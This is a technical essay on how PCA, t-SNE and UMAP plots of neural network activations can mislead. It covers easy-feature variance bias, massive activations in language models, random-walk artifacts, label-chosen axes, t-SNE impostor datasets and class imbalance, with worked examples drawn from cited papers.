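The variance a feature takes up doesn't depend only on how easy it is to learn. In transformers trained to answer questions about sentences, features with more possible answers took up more variance near the output. In transformers trained to classify sequences of letters, features that the network reported earlier in its answer did too. The bias towards easy features isn't universal. In small networks trained with moderate dropout and Adam, a common training algorithm, the hard feature took up slightly more variance. In ResNets, a type of image network, an object's shape took up more variance than its colour, although colour was easier to learn. When the researchers switched to images of three objects with yes-or-no labels, colour and texture took up more variance than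 shape. It is therefore hard to predict from the task alone which variable will dominate a plot.

In multi-task experiments, the network often receives the task's identity as a direct input, so task identity is about as easy as a feature can be. We should expect it to account for much of the variance, as it does in the toy codes, and we can learn little about what the tasks share from a plot that separates cleanly by task.

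"Bias" may not be the right word here, since the features require different computations and differences in variance have real effects, as Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge. A smaller change to the activations is enough to flip the network's answer for the hard feature than for the easy one. When the researchers trained new classifiers on the layer to predict a label that both features predicted equally well, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature if both were highly predictive.

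They answer that our conclusions about the network are biased, whatever we call the differences themselves. This seems right, since we use a PCA plot to check whether a variable is present, and the hard feature was present and necessary for half of the network's outputs. But ignoring variance altogether wouldn't help. The two outputs can depend on at most two directions in the last hidden layer, so most directions have no effect on the answers, and treating all directions as equally important would mostly highlight noise.

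### A single direction that dominates language models

In language models, the leading component may have almost nothing to do with the text. These models split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute an activation vector for each. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a few units whose values, at a single token position, are hundreds or thousands of times larger than is typical and stay much the same whatever the input. These values influence which tokens the model attends to, and removing them can make the model worse.

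To estimate the effect on PCA, suppose a layer has 4,096 units, each with a variance of 1 except for one that jumps to 1,000 on 1% of the tokens. That unit's variance is about 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900, which is 71% of the layer's total.

Real models are often more extreme. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the first component's share of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. It ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, with GPT-2 at 97%. A PCA plot of such a layer may show a few extreme points and a dense lump of all the others.

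This also makes "variance explained" a misleading figure. Suppose the first component explains 97% of the variance and the second 0.5%. A plot of the two explains 97.5% of the variance, but it shows only 0.5/3, or about 17%, of the variance outside the first component. Delisle and Tan found the same problem with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild activation vectors from a small number of features. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

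Leaving out the first token of each text sometimes solves the problem. This reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. A more general remedy is to subtract the first component from every vector and run PCA again. Delisle and Tan did something close to this before they trained improved autoencoders. Researchers should first check what the component encodes, because in the toy codes this step would remove the task variable. Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation also shrinks the extreme units, but it magnifies units that contain only noise.

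### Smooth curves from random drift

PCA can also produce orderly pictures from data with no meaningful structure at all. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that takes one random step after another in a space with far more dimensions than steps. Random steps in such a space are almost perpendicular to one another, so all long random walks have nearly the same shape, and PCA recovers it. After t of n steps, the position along component k is proportional to

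cos(πkt/n),

and the component explains a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component therefore explains 61% and the second 15%, which looks like strong evidence of simple structure. Because cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, plotting one against the other gives a smooth parabola. The formulas closely matched a simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions.

The same effect can create class separation. Suppose a researcher records neurons whose activity drifts randomly over a session, with task A in the first half and task B in the second. The first component, cos(πt/n), is positive in the first half and negative in the second, so it separates the tasks perfectly even if no neuron responds to either task. If task B instead occupies the middle half of the session, with task A before and after, the second component separates the tasks. Mixing the tasks from trial to trial prevents this.

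Order matters in plots of successive training checkpoints or successive layers, but not when a researcher feeds unrelated inputs to a trained network, because its weights are fixed and don't drift. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tracked the weights of ResNet-50 during training, the paths looked much like random walks, with an extra drift in one direction that appeared mostly in the first component. *the purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar problem in plots of activations from layer to layer. One component rises steadily with depth while another peaks in the middle layers, and people interpret them as two different behaviours, although a random walk would produce the same pattern.

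Smooth signals can mislead without any randomness in the steps. Suppose every neuron follows the same signal z(t), but with a slightly different delay τ. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* points out that neuron i's response is then roughly

aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t),

where aᵢ is the neuron's strength and z′ is the slope of the signal. PCA finds a second component that follows the slope, although there is only one signal. In recordings from monkeys' brains, *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* reports that the principal components traced curved, rotating paths, and that these survived when the experimenters shuffled the conditions separately for each neuron. The rotation therefore didn't depend on how the neurons worked together in particular conditions.

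Some such curves may still be informative. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) treats the turning points in its PCA plots of training as meaningful, but only because they match changes in the models' errors on unfamiliar data. A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* suggests comparing the eigenvalues with those from randomly permuted data. Simulated random walks are a better comparison, because permuting the data removes the dependence between steps and would make even a random walk look highly significant.

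### Projections chosen with the labels

If PCA doesn't separate the classes, a researcher may be tempted to choose axes that do. Cashman and colleagues describe a chemistry paper in which PCA of 42 samples didn't clearly separate three species of turmeric plant. The chemists then switched to a method that uses the species labels, which produced three separate groups. The species may well differ, but a method that uses the labels can produce separate groups even when the classes don't differ.

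If two groups of n activation vectors come from the same distribution, with a variance of 1 in each of d directions, their averages will be about √(2d/n) apart by chance. For 50 vectors per group and 1,000 units, this distance is √40 ≈ 6.3. Projecting the vectors onto the line between the two averages makes the groups appear 6.3 standard deviations apart, with a wide gap between them. New vectors from the same distribution would overlap completely on that line. A linear probe would fit the labels even more closely, because it can separate so few points however they are labelled. Such a plot should therefore show only points that weren't used to choose its axes.

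Less obvious uses of the labels cause milder versions of the problem. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) runs PCA without labels but then picks the one of 150 components that best separates sentences in two languages. With 100 sentences per language and meaningless labels, the best of 150 components would typically separate the groups by about 0.4 standard deviations. We would expect a much larger separation between real languages, but one of this size could be mistaken for a weak effect.

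Researchers also commonly run PCA on the class means rather than on individual samples. Those who study the shapes of bones and faces call this between-group PCA. In *Thirty years of geometric morphometrics*, 100 women randomly split into two groups overlapped completely in an ordinary PCA plot but separated slightly in between-group PCA. *An Exploration of Pathologies of Multilevel Principal Components Analysis in Statistical Models* shows that such false differences can look strong when groups are small and shrink as the samples per group increase. This fits the formula above, in which the gap falls as n grows.

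Labels can also be used to make a more informative plot than PCA provides. One can train a size probe on task A and another on task B, then plot held-out points from both tasks with one probe's output on each axis. In the toy example, the points fall along a rising diagonal if the code is shared and along a falling diagonal if it is reversed. If the codes are separate, the points form a cross, with task A spread along one axis and task B along the other. The plot distinguishes all three cases because it keeps both coding directions, even if they have little variance.

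### What a PCA plot can establish

PCA's great advantage is that it is linear. *PCA-Plus* notes that PCA preserves measurable relationships between points, unlike t-SNE and similar methods. Distances in the plot are never greater than in the full space, so if PCA separates two classes without using their labels, those points are also separate in the full space. The gap may still come from drift or another confound.

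Parallel directions stay parallel when projected onto a plot, unless they are perpendicular to it and shrink to points. A researcher can therefore draw an arrow from the "small" mean to the "large" mean in each task and compare the arrows. If they clearly point in different directions, the tasks don't share the code perfectly. If they are parallel, the code may still differ, because unrelated directions can easily look aligned in two dimensions. Two unrelated coding directions in a layer of 100 units usually have a cosine near zero, but after projection onto an arbitrary plane, the absolute value of the cosine averages 0.64.

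A useful check is to calculate how much of each coding direction the plot retains, which is the squared length of the direction's arrow in the plot divided by its squared length in the full space. For size, the plot of the shared toy code retains 100%. The plot of the separate code retains only 50% in each task when it falsely shows a shared axis.

The safest approach is to use the plot for illustration and calculate everything else in the full space. *Representations in Motion* (2026) does this in a study of how Llama-3.1-8B's activations change from layer to layer during tasks such as lying and spatial reasoning. It includes PCA plots for every layer but computes all its cosines from the complete activation vectors.

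## How t-SNE draws its picture and what it discards

PCA can give a poor picture even when a layer's clusters are cleanly separated. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) plots ten clusters whose centres are all equally far apart. The centres span nine dimensions, and two principal components can show only two of them, so the clusters overlap. t-SNE draws ten separate groups because it works out which points are near neighbours, discards most of the information about longer distances, and arranges the points afresh on the page instead of projecting them. But whether two tasks share a variable usually depends on the longer distances.

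### From distances to neighbour probabilities

Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, begin by turning distances into probabilities. Imagine drawing a neighbour for the activation vector hᵢ at random, with nearer vectors more likely to come up. The probability of drawing hⱼ follows a bell curve centred on hᵢ:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖hᵢ − hₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

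where the sum runs over all the other points and σᵢ is the width of the curve. A narrow curve concentrates the probability on the few nearest points, and a wide one spreads it out.

The user doesn't choose the widths directly but sets a single number, the perplexity, which is defined as

perplexity = 2ᴴ, with H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i).

Perplexity measures the effective number of neighbours. If 30 points have equal probability and the rest have none, the perplexity is 30. For each point, the program tries a width for its curve, computes the perplexity, and widens or narrows the curve until the perplexity reaches the chosen value. Points in crowded regions get narrow curves and isolated points get wide ones, which hides much of the difference in density. Typical perplexities are between 5 and 50. If a class has fewer points than the perplexity, some of their neighbours must come from other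 classes.

Finally, the program averages the two directions for each pair. With n points,

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

The probabilities for any one point then add up to more than 1/(2n), however far it is from the others. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this formula so that outliers would have a definite place in the plot.

### Arranging the points on the page

Each activation vector hᵢ gets a position yᵢ on the page. The similarity of two positions follows a different curve, which falls off much more slowly than the bell curve:

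wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²), qᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / (sum of w over all pairs).

The slow fall-off compensates for a shortage of space. A point in ten dimensions can have many more moderately distant neighbours than a flat page can fit at the right distance. The predecessor of t-SNE used a bell curve on the page as well as in the data, and many weak attractions crushed the clusters together in the middle. Similarity falls to 1% of its maximum at a distance of 2.1 with the bell curve exp(−‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²), but at almost 10 with the slower curve. Moderate gaps in the data can therefore become wide gaps in the plot.

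The program moves the positions to make the q's match the p's as closely as possible. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ),

which penalises the two kinds of mistake very differently. Drawing near neighbours far apart makes a large p meet a small q, which is expensive. Drawing distant points close together costs little, because the p in front of the logarithm is tiny. The only cost is that the pair uses up some of the total q, which always adds up to 1.

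At each step, the program moves yᵢ in proportion to

Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ) wᵢⱼ (yⱼ − yᵢ).

The term with pᵢⱼ pulls yᵢ towards yⱼ, and the term with qᵢⱼ pushes it away. For pairs far apart in the layer, pᵢⱼ is practically zero, so only the push remains. This push is the same whether the original distance was large or enormous.

t-SNE starts by placing the points at random, very close together. For the first 50 of 1,000 steps, van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied every pᵢⱼ by 4, which they call early exaggeration. The extra attraction pulls clusters into tight clumps with empty space around them, so whole clumps can move past one another more easily. *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) reports that the widely used later version multiplies by 12 for the first 250 steps.

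t-SNE places the points without using class labels, which only determine the colours, so it avoids the false separation that comes from using labels to choose axes. But different random starts give different plots, and van der Maaten and Hinton saw little harm in running the program several times and picking the best one. They argued that the aim is to see the structure of the data at hand, not to make predictions about new data. That reasoning doesn't apply when a researcher presents the plot as evidence for a particular variable, because choosing the run in which the classes separate most cleanly uses the labels to select the plot.

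Before running t-SNE, Van der Maaten and Hinton reduced their data to 30 dimensions with PCA, and many users still do something similar. This step can remove a shared variable that accounts for little of the variance. Also, t-SNE has no formula for placing a new activation vector on an existing plot, so a probe trained on the plotted positions can't be properly tested on held-out points.

### How UMAP differs

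Uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP) is a newer method that produces similar-looking plots. *On UMAP's true loss function* (Damrich and Hamprecht, 2021) explains how it differs from t-SNE. UMAP gives each point a similarity above zero only with its k nearest neighbours and with points that count it among theirs, and it doesn't make the similarities add up to 1 over the whole dataset. Its objective treats each pair as a separate yes-or-no question about whether the two points are neighbours. UMAP usually starts from a calculated layout instead of a random one. To save time, it pushes each point away from a few randomly chosen points rather than from all of them. Damrich and Hamprecht show that this sampling makes the repulsion far weaker than UMAP's published objective implies. The resulting plot reflects little more than which points are nearest neighbours. When they ran UMAP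 on 1,000 points that formed a flat ring, starting from the correct positions, it squeezed the ring almost into a thin line.

### Adding a constant to every squared distance

One consequence of the t-SNE formulas is that adding the same number C to every squared distance doesn't change the plot at all. For a squared distance D,

exp(−(D + C) / 2σᵢ²) = exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) × exp(−D / 2σᵢ²).

The factor exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) appears in the numerator of p(j|i) and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Each p(j|i) is therefore unchanged at any given width, so the perplexity search gives the same width. Multiplying every distance by the same number also has no effect, because the widths scale in proportion.

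Suppose a layer produces two clusters of 11 points each. Squared distances are 1 within a cluster and 9 between clusters, and the perplexity is 15. The table compares these data with the same data after adding 100 to every squared distance. The silhouette score, a common measure of clustering, is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is a point's average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 means perfect clustering and 0 means none.

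| | Original data | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distances within and between clusters | 1 and 9 | 101 and 109 |
| Distance between clusters relative to distance within | 3.00 | 1.04 |
| Silhouette score in the full space | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| σ² from the perplexity search | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Neighbour probability on a point's own cluster | 87% | 87% |
| Gap between clusters in the best possible plot | 2.5 | 2.5 |
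| Silhouette score in the best possible plot | 1 | 1 |

In this example, t-SNE can match the probabilities exactly by putting each cluster at a single point, with the two points 2.5 apart. The plot is therefore perfectly clustered even though distances between clusters are only 4% longer than distances within them.

With enough dimensions, we can always add a constant C to the squared distance between every pair of points. If each point moves √(C/2) along its own new axis, any two points then differ by √(C/2) along each of two new axes, which adds exactly C to their squared distance.

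Independent noise spread over many directions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance between points. If 5,000 of a layer's directions contain only such noise, with a variance of 0.01 in each, they add about 100 to every squared distance, give or take 2. t-SNE cancels out a constant added to all the squared distances, so its plot can show the structure underneath the noise. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) base their criticism of t-SNE on this cancellation, but acknowledge that it may be useful for filtering out such noise.

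A low silhouette score in the full space doesn't mean that a linear probe would perform poorly, either. The score compares distances that include every direction, whereas a probe measures position along a single direction. In the noisy layer just described, two cluster centres could be √8 ≈ 2.8 apart along a direction where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The silhouette score would be about 0.04, yet a probe could classify every point correctly.

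### When real clusters are sure to appear

Linderman and Steinerberger proved that t-SNE pulls real clusters together during early exaggeration. Their main condition is that for any two points in the same cluster,

pᵢⱼ ≥ 1 / (10 × n × cluster size).

The cluster's diameter on the page then shrinks exponentially to a limit that is small if its points have little similarity to other clusters. The proof works best with an exaggeration factor of about a tenth of the number of points. The researchers calculate that the standard factor of 12, with the standard step size of 200, also meets the proof's requirements for up to roughly 20,000 points. They argue only informally that two clusters are unlikely to shrink to the same place.

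Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved this missing part for clusters that are roughly spherical and well separated. Clusters are roughly spherical if most distances within a cluster are close to a single value, and well separated if the squared distances between clusters are larger than those within them by a factor that grows slowly with n. With at least 99% probability over the random starts, t-SNE then places every point at least twice as far from any point outside its cluster as from any point inside it.

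t-SNE can separate bell-shaped clusters in d dimensions, with a variance of 1 in every direction, when their centres are only about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 dimensions this is 10, although two points in the same cluster are typically 141 apart. Squared distances within a cluster are about 2d, with random variation proportional to √d. If two centres are Δ apart, the squared distances between their clusters are larger by about Δ². The 2d is common to all these distances and cancels, so Δ² only has to stand out against the random variation, which requires a Δ of around d^(1/4).

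The same proof shows that the cluster centres barely move from their starting positions during this phase. Those positions are random, so chance determines which clusters end up next to each other.

Under these guarantees, data with clusters of the right kind will produce a plot with clusters, but clusters in the plot don't guarantee clusters of the same strength in the data. The guarantees also cover only the early exaggeration phase, and researchers disagree about how much the plot changes afterwards. When Linderman and Steinerberger ran t-SNE on handwritten digits, this phase did nearly all the clustering, and the later steps mostly rearranged the result. In Li and Mossel's simulations with points on a high-dimensional sphere, the plot after early exaggeration differed considerably from the final one.

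### Different data with the same plot

*On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) notes that users have seen t-SNE produce clusters that aren't in the data, and that its settings can strongly affect the picture. Bergam and colleagues prove that every dataset with a non-zero silhouette score has "impostors". These are datasets with scores as close to zero as one likes but exactly the same set of possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity.

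One impostor dataset was built from measurements of gene activity in 2,638 blood cells. It kept each cell's neighbours in the same order as in the real data, from nearest to farthest. The t-SNE plots of the two datasets were hard to tell apart and showed the same groups of cells. But in a chart of the actual distances between cells, the groups were much fainter in the impostor than in the real data. A reader of the impostor's t-SNE plot would therefore group the cells correctly but overestimate how distinct the groups are.

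By the same argument, every plot that t-SNE can produce also comes from some set of nearly equidistant points. Shrinking any dataset until every squared distance is below 0.01, then adding 1 to each squared distance, leaves its t-SNE plots unchanged but makes all the points almost equally far apart. Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances among 200 equidistant points by no more than about 1% and obtained strikingly different plots depending on the changes.

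Data with nearly equal pairwise distances aren't unusual in high dimensions. If a layer had 4,096 independent units with equal variance, the standard deviation of its squared distances would be only about 2% of their average. (Real layers vary more, because their units are correlated.) A researcher who compares t-SNE plots of a layer at two training checkpoints might therefore see very different arrangements even though the distances have barely changed.

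When more than three points are all the same distance apart, no point has nearer neighbours than any other, and Li and Mossel prove that the best plot by t-SNE's own measure puts them all in the same place. With a large number of random points on a high-dimensional sphere, the best plot squeezes nearly all of them into a tiny region. An actual run may never reach such an arrangement, because the program starts from a random one and only makes small improvements. Li and Mossel suggest that t-SNE might sometimes work well because it stops at a good arrangement that isn't the best by its own measure.

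### Sensitive to central points, insensitive to outliers

The impostors have the same groups as the original data, but Bergam and colleagues also found ways to hide groups. They drew 400 points from two bell-shaped clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. Then they added a single point at the average of the others, and the clusters disappeared from the plot. PCA was almost unaffected.

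The extra point is so disruptive because the middle of the data is empty in high dimensions. Two points in the same cluster have a squared distance of about 4,000, while the squared distance from either to the average is only a little over 2,000, so a point added at the average becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point. By the formulas above, at a perplexity of 30 it receives roughly half of each point's neighbour probability. To reach an effective count of 30 neighbours, the search must widen the bell curve until the other half of the probability is spread over most of the dataset, and such a wide curve barely distinguishes one cluster from the other.

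In a less extreme experiment, Bergam and colleagues represented each of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics by 1,024 activations from the language model RoBERTa. They then added 220 artificial points, each halfway between a random group of articles and the centre of a large cluster. This halved the plot's silhouette score for the original articles. An ordinary dataset could contain similar points, such as articles that mix two topics.

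t-SNE can also draw distant points too close to the rest. When the researchers added 1,100 far outliers to the same articles, the five topics remained just as clear and the outliers blended into the plot. They prove that t-SNE can't draw any point much further from the rest than about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest, however remote it is in the data. In practice the gap was rarely more than 0.2 times the diameter. The limit exists because the formula for pᵢⱼ gives even the most remote point a minimum total similarity, and a point drawn too far away would have too little similarity on the page to match it.

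In one example, the researchers plotted 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the legitimate transactions, whereas t-SNE mixed them together. The two methods should fail in opposite ways on language models with massive activations, where a few extreme tokens can dominate a PCA plot but may not look unusual in a t-SNE plot.

Running PCA first means that constants don't cancel exactly, but Bergam and colleagues still obtained similar plots from datasets with very different cluster strengths. UMAP had most of the same weaknesses in their tests. A single central point affected it less, but it tended to place outliers deep inside clusters instead of at the edges.

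### Real clusters that t-SNE misses

Even with these guarantees, a t-SNE plot can fail to show clusters that exist in the data. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, give five examples with between 58,000 and 11 million samples, including sensor readings from the space shuttle, radar measurements of a forest and simulated particle collisions. In each dataset, points have many more near neighbours in their own cluster than in others, but the t-SNE plot shows a single ball or diamond, in some cases broken into many small pieces.

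The researchers tried the three smallest datasets again with perplexities from 10 to 150, and the main clusters still didn't appear. Two improved optimisation algorithms mostly reached a lower KL divergence, but they didn't show the clusters either. A different method, stochastic cluster embedding, showed them clearly, although its plots had a higher KL divergence than any of the t-SNE plots. Because t-SNE works by minimising KL divergence, the plots that hid the clusters counted as better solutions than the ones that showed them.

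Yang, Chen and Corander also checked whether real data meet the conditions of the two proofs. With perplexity at its default of 30, Linderman and Steinerberger's condition failed for 23% of the pairs of points within clusters in a set of object photographs and for 48% in a set of handwritten digits. It failed for over 90% of pairs in two artificial datasets with long, curved clusters, because points at opposite ends of a curve aren't neighbours. No dataset that Yang, Chen and Corander checked met Arora and colleagues' separation condition.

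t-SNE can still work on data that break these conditions. It draws handwritten digits very well, although they break the conditions too, and the proofs don't explain its success on such data. Deciding which clusters are real also takes some judgement, because the researchers sorted the points by manually assigned labels before looking for the pattern. Even so, an absent cluster in a t-SNE plot is only weak evidence that a variable is missing, about as weak as a failed linear probe.

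### The three toy codes in a t-SNE plot

The shared and reversed toy codes put the four clouds in the same places. Since t-SNE doesn't use labels, it draws exactly the same picture for both, apart from the colours, if the random start is the same.

In a PCA plot, the colours are enough to tell the two codes apart, but in a t-SNE plot it means nothing which side a cloud is on. The squared distances between the condition means show why:

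| Squared distance from "A, large" to | Shared | Separate | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, small | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B, large | 36 | 38 | 40 |
| B, small | 40 | 38 | 36 |

The three codes differ only in the distances between tasks. These distances determine the parallelism score, because for any four means

u_A · u_B = ½ [D(A large, B small) + D(A small, B large) − D(A large, B large) − D(A small, B small)],

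where D is the squared distance and u_A and u_B are the coding directions. For the shared code this is ½(40 + 40 − 36 − 36) = 4. Each coding direction has a length of 2, so the cosine is 4/(2 × 2) = 1. The same calculation gives 0 for the separate code and −1 for the reversed one. To tell the codes apart, a method has to distinguish squared distances of 36, 38 and 40.

At ordinary settings, t-SNE can't show that the other size in the same task is nearer than the other task. Suppose each condition has 100 points, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate, and the perplexity is 30. Each point then has enough neighbours in its own cloud, and σ is below 0.1 for most points. For those points, the bell curve has fallen below e⁻²⁰⁰ of its height at a squared distance of 4 (the other size in the same task) and below e⁻¹⁸⁰⁰ at 36 (the other task). Both values are effectively zero,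 so the plot doesn't preserve the difference between the two distances.

All three codes therefore produce four islands whose arrangement depends largely on the random start. "A, large" may land beside "B, large" in one run, which looks like a shared code, and beside "B, small" in the next. A researcher can avoid some of this randomness by starting from the PCA positions, and Damrich and Hamprecht mention earlier work in which t-SNE captured more large-scale structure with an informative start. But the large-scale arrangement then comes mainly from the starting layout, so the researcher might as well look at the PCA plot.

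Raising the perplexity far above the usual range recovers a little of the difference between the two codes. At a perplexity of 250, the bell curve around a point has to be wide enough to include points from the other task. In the shared code, a point in "A, large" then has about 3.7% of its neighbour probability on "B, large" and 2.7% on "B, small". In the separate code, it has about 3.2% on each. The shared code's small preference for "B, large" might affect the layout, but nobody could tell from the finished plot whether it had.

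A t-SNE plot can't show whether two coding directions are parallel, even if it keeps the 30 nearest neighbours of every point in exactly the right order. Whether they are parallel depends on how the clusters lie relative to one another, and one could rotate a whole isolated cluster and move it elsewhere on the page without changing any point's neighbours. Comparing arrows drawn from "small" to "large" is therefore meaningless in a t-SNE plot, though it is reasonable in a PCA plot.

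t-SNE can still show what tasks share when they nearly overlap. One of van der Maaten and Hinton's datasets contains photographs of 20 objects from 72 angles each. t-SNE drew many of the objects as separate loops, with neighbouring angles side by side. Four of the objects were toy cars, and their photographs formed four bands lined up by orientation, because different cars look alike from the same angle. This alignment correctly suggested that the cars have orientation in common. The clouds in the toy example are too far apart to line up this way even when the code is shared, so a lack of alignment is not evidence against sharing.

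### Using t-SNE to find hypotheses

Researchers often want to explore local neighbourhoods, which t-SNE can preserve well. Van der Maaten and Hinton tested this on handwritten digits by giving each image the label of its nearest neighbour. The error rate was 5.75% with the original 784 pixels and 5.13% with the two coordinates of a t-SNE plot. This version of t-SNE also used images not shown in the plot to calculate the similarities. Such good results depend on the data having a fairly simple structure. Li and Mossel prove that if points are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, any method that draws them in two dimensions must put nearly every point close to one that was originally far away.

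Exploratory plots can also reveal patterns that PCA misses. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) used UMAP to study a small language model with 16 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each of the 260,000 points represented a token in its context, using 16 numbers rather than an activation vector. There was one number per head, roughly measuring how that head's weights affect the prediction of the token. The plot had an unexpected fin-shaped region made up of spaces that follow other spaces, and the number of preceding spaces tended to increase towards the edge of the fin. A plot of the first three principal components didn't show the fin, even though they explained 98% of the variance.

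The researchers looked for evidence that didn't depend on a single picture. They varied UMAP's neighbour setting from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and kept only what appeared at every setting. In the original 16 numbers, they found that the averages changed with the number of preceding spaces. They also trained three more copies of the model from different random starts, and the fin appeared in all of them, although it developed differently in two. These checks make it unlikely that the fin is an artifact of UMAP. How the model keeps track of the spaces is still unknown, and the model has only about 3 million weights.

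A researcher looking for a shared variable could work in the same way. If a t-SNE plot of one task suggests that a layer groups its inputs by some unexpected property, the researcher can next label new inputs from every task by that property. They can then use the complete activation vectors to train a probe on one task, test it on another, and compare the coding directions. The inputs need to be new because the plot influenced the choice of property, and some property will often appear to fit the original data by chance.

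## How unequal class sizes change plots and scores

Unequal numbers of samples in each class can produce a pattern in a plot or a high probe score. Probes, PCA and t-SNE normally give every sample the same weight, so a class with 950 samples affects the result far more than one with 50, even if the network encodes both equally well.

### Accuracy when one class is rare

If 90% of the test samples are "large", a probe that outputs "large" for every sample has 90% accuracy. Two common measures correct for this. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class, so this probe scores (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%. AUC (the AUROC that Lee and Kondor used) measures how reliably a probe ranks "large" samples above "small" ones. Ties count half, and this probe ties every pair, so it scores 0.5.

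Balanced accuracy depends on the probe's threshold, and AUC doesn't. Imagine that the class means are two standard deviations apart along the probe's direction, with bell-shaped noise. If 90% of the training samples are large, logistic regression moves its threshold from the midpoint to just beyond the mean of the rare class. It then gets more than half of the rare samples wrong:

| Rule | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
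|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "large" | 90% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Probe trained on the 90/10 data | 93% | 72% | 0.92 |
| Same probe, threshold at the midpoint | 84% | 84% | 0.92 |

With the threshold at the midpoint, the probe is less accurate than always predicting the more common class, although it recognises both classes well. AUC is therefore a better measure of whether the variable can be read at all. Neither measure makes up for too little data. If the test set has only ten rare samples, classifying one of them differently changes balanced accuracy by five percentage points.

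Unequal classes can also invalidate a transfer test if the researcher first subtracts each task's average activation vector, because the average depends on the mix of classes. Suppose 90% of the samples are large in task A and 10% are large in task B. In the shared toy code, the average first coordinate is then 0.8 in A and −0.8 in B. After subtraction, "large" and "small" are at 0.2 and −1.8 in A, but at 1.8 and −0.2 in B. A probe with its threshold halfway between the two class means in A, at −0.8, labels everything in B as large. Its balanced accuracy in B is 50%, even though the two tasks share the same code. The AUC is still 1 because only the threshold is wrong.

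### Rare classes drop down the list of components

The variance between two classes depends on their sizes as well as the distance between them. Let a fraction p of the samples belong to one class and the rest to the other, and let Δ be the arrow between the two means. The overall mean is (1 − p)‖Δ‖ from the first class mean and p‖Δ‖ from the second, so the variance between the classes is

p(1 − p)²‖Δ‖² + (1 − p)p²‖Δ‖² = p(1 − p)‖Δ‖².

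If the means of two classes are 4 apart, the variance between the classes is 4 when they are equal in size and 0.76 when the split is 95/5. Suppose an irrelevant direction has a variance of 2. If we ignore the noise within classes, PCA ranks this direction second in the equal sample and first in the unequal one, although the network is the same. The ranking reverses when the rare class falls below about 15% of the sample.

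The same thing can happen in the shared toy code. If 98% of the samples come from task A, the variance of task falls from 9 to 0.71, below that of size, so size becomes the first component. Any measure based on shares of variance, including reverse predictivity, changes with the class proportions in the sample.

### In t-SNE, area follows the number of points

t-SNE's perplexity search evens out differences in density, so points end up similarly spaced in the plot, and a class with three times as many points takes up roughly three times the area.

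Narayan, Berger and Cho (2021), in *Assessing Single-Cell Transcriptomic Variability through Density-Preserving Data Visualization*, measured this effect in gene activity from 41,861 immune cells of seven lung cancer patients. The sample contained 9,217 neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) from blood and 2,861 from tumours. Gene activity varied to a similar extent within the two groups, but t-SNE gave the tumour cells much less space. The researchers also calculated each cell's local radius, roughly the average distance to its nearest neighbours. The radii in the t-SNE plot were almost unrelated to those in the data (R² = 0.004). For UMAP, R² was 0.045.

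Their remedy, den-SNE, adds a term to the t-SNE objective that rewards agreement between local radii in the plot and in the data. densMAP does the same for UMAP. R² rose to 0.650 for den-SNE and 0.590 for densMAP. Some improvement was inevitable, because both methods optimise this radius directly. But den-SNE's average R² was still 0.657 when the researchers instead counted the points within a fixed distance. These methods make the size of a cluster more meaningful, but they don't recover the distances between clusters, which determine whether two tasks share a coding direction.

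Class size also affects which points count as neighbours in t-SNE. If a class has 10 points among 1,000 others, a perplexity of 30 means that at least 16% of the neighbour probability for each point in the small class must go to other classes, however far away they are.

Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, tracked this in a dataset with three well-separated clusters of 50 points. They kept the strongest links, which made up 90% of the total weight, and measured how much of that weight joined points in the same cluster. The share was 100% at a perplexity of 68, 92% at 80 and 37% at 149, where all links have nearly equal weight. The share could reach 100% at 68, even though each cluster had only 50 points, because the researchers had dropped the weak links between clusters.

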